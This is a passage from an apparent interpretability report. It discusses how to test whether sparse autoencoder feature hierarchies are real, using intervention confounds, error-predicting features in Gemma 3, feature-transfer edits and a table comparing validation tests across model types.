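After adding a parent's direction to get $x'$, researchers can't simply run the SAE again and check whether the child is more active. A parent and child often have similar directions, so adding the parent's also moves the vector toward the child's. In the "Lily" example, the general direction $g$ and the absorbing feature's direction $(g+l)/\sqrt2$ have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Adding one unit of $g$ moves the vector 0.71 units along the child's direction, even if the network doesn't connect the two. A fair comparison would add other directions that are equally similar to the child's. Gates also cause false passes, because switching off a parent in a Tree SAE always switches off its children.

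Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, tested whether SAE features that predict a language model's mistakes also cause them. They used two sizes of Gemma 3 and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with several prompt formats and answer orders. First they removed features that seemed to depend on the format, such as those that respond to a particular answer letter. This left 55 features they could test without information about which answer was correct. They set each feature to zero, set it to its average value, or increased it, and measured the change in the model's preference for the correct answer.

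The selected features changed this preference more than randomly chosen active features did, and corrected wrong answers more often. But the model's answer rarely changed. The direction of the effect was also unstable, so a feature that made the correct answer more likely in one format could make it less likely in another. In a hierarchy, the claim that a parent makes its children more likely specifies a direction, so a link whose effect reverses when the answers are reordered doesn't support it.

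The screening was important. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted an earlier method for finding features linked to errors. Its features had larger effects at the last token of the prompt, but 95.5% of them failed the check for dependence on format, and changing them didn't significantly improve the correction rate.

Even precise edits are weak evidence that a dictionary is the right one. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether transferring selected features from "Tokyo" to "Paris" could change a model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, while leaving its answer for the language spoken there as French. Trained BatchTopK SAEs scored about 0.72 to 0.74 on such edits. SAEs with fixed random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, and SAEs with restricted directions reached 0.78. Because the features to transfer are selected by training, a combination of them can produce the right edit even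 if no single feature has the right meaning.

A convincing test of a link between a parent feature and its child would compare their effects. Adding the "dog" direction should make text about any breed more likely, while adding the "poodle" direction should favour poodles in particular. The earlier experiment on Pythia by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues didn't separate the levels in this way. Such a separation would show that one direction has a more general effect than the other, but it wouldn't rule out a different hierarchy that predicts the same effects.

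### Which tests have been used

The table gives examples from this section and earlier ones. A dash means that this report has given no example so far, though someone may have run the test.

| Test | Image and topic models | Deep VAEs | SAEs and SAE hierarchies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hierarchy | Bars for wake-sleep; shapes and lines for the compositional network; the Random Hierarchy Model for diffusion models | – | Trees of known features, with *SynthSAEBench* scoring features but not links |
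| Repetition | – | – | Features compared across random starts, but not links |
| Null control | – | – | Random networks and partly random SAEs for features; randomly assigned siblings for family structure |
| Human judgement | Word and topic intrusion, for models with one layer of topics | Inspection of selected images, without a formal test | Language-model ratings of features, but not of links |
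| Intervention | Changes to features of Stable Diffusion at different noise levels | New noise in some layers while the others stay fixed | Changes to single features; comparison of parent and child directions in Pythia |
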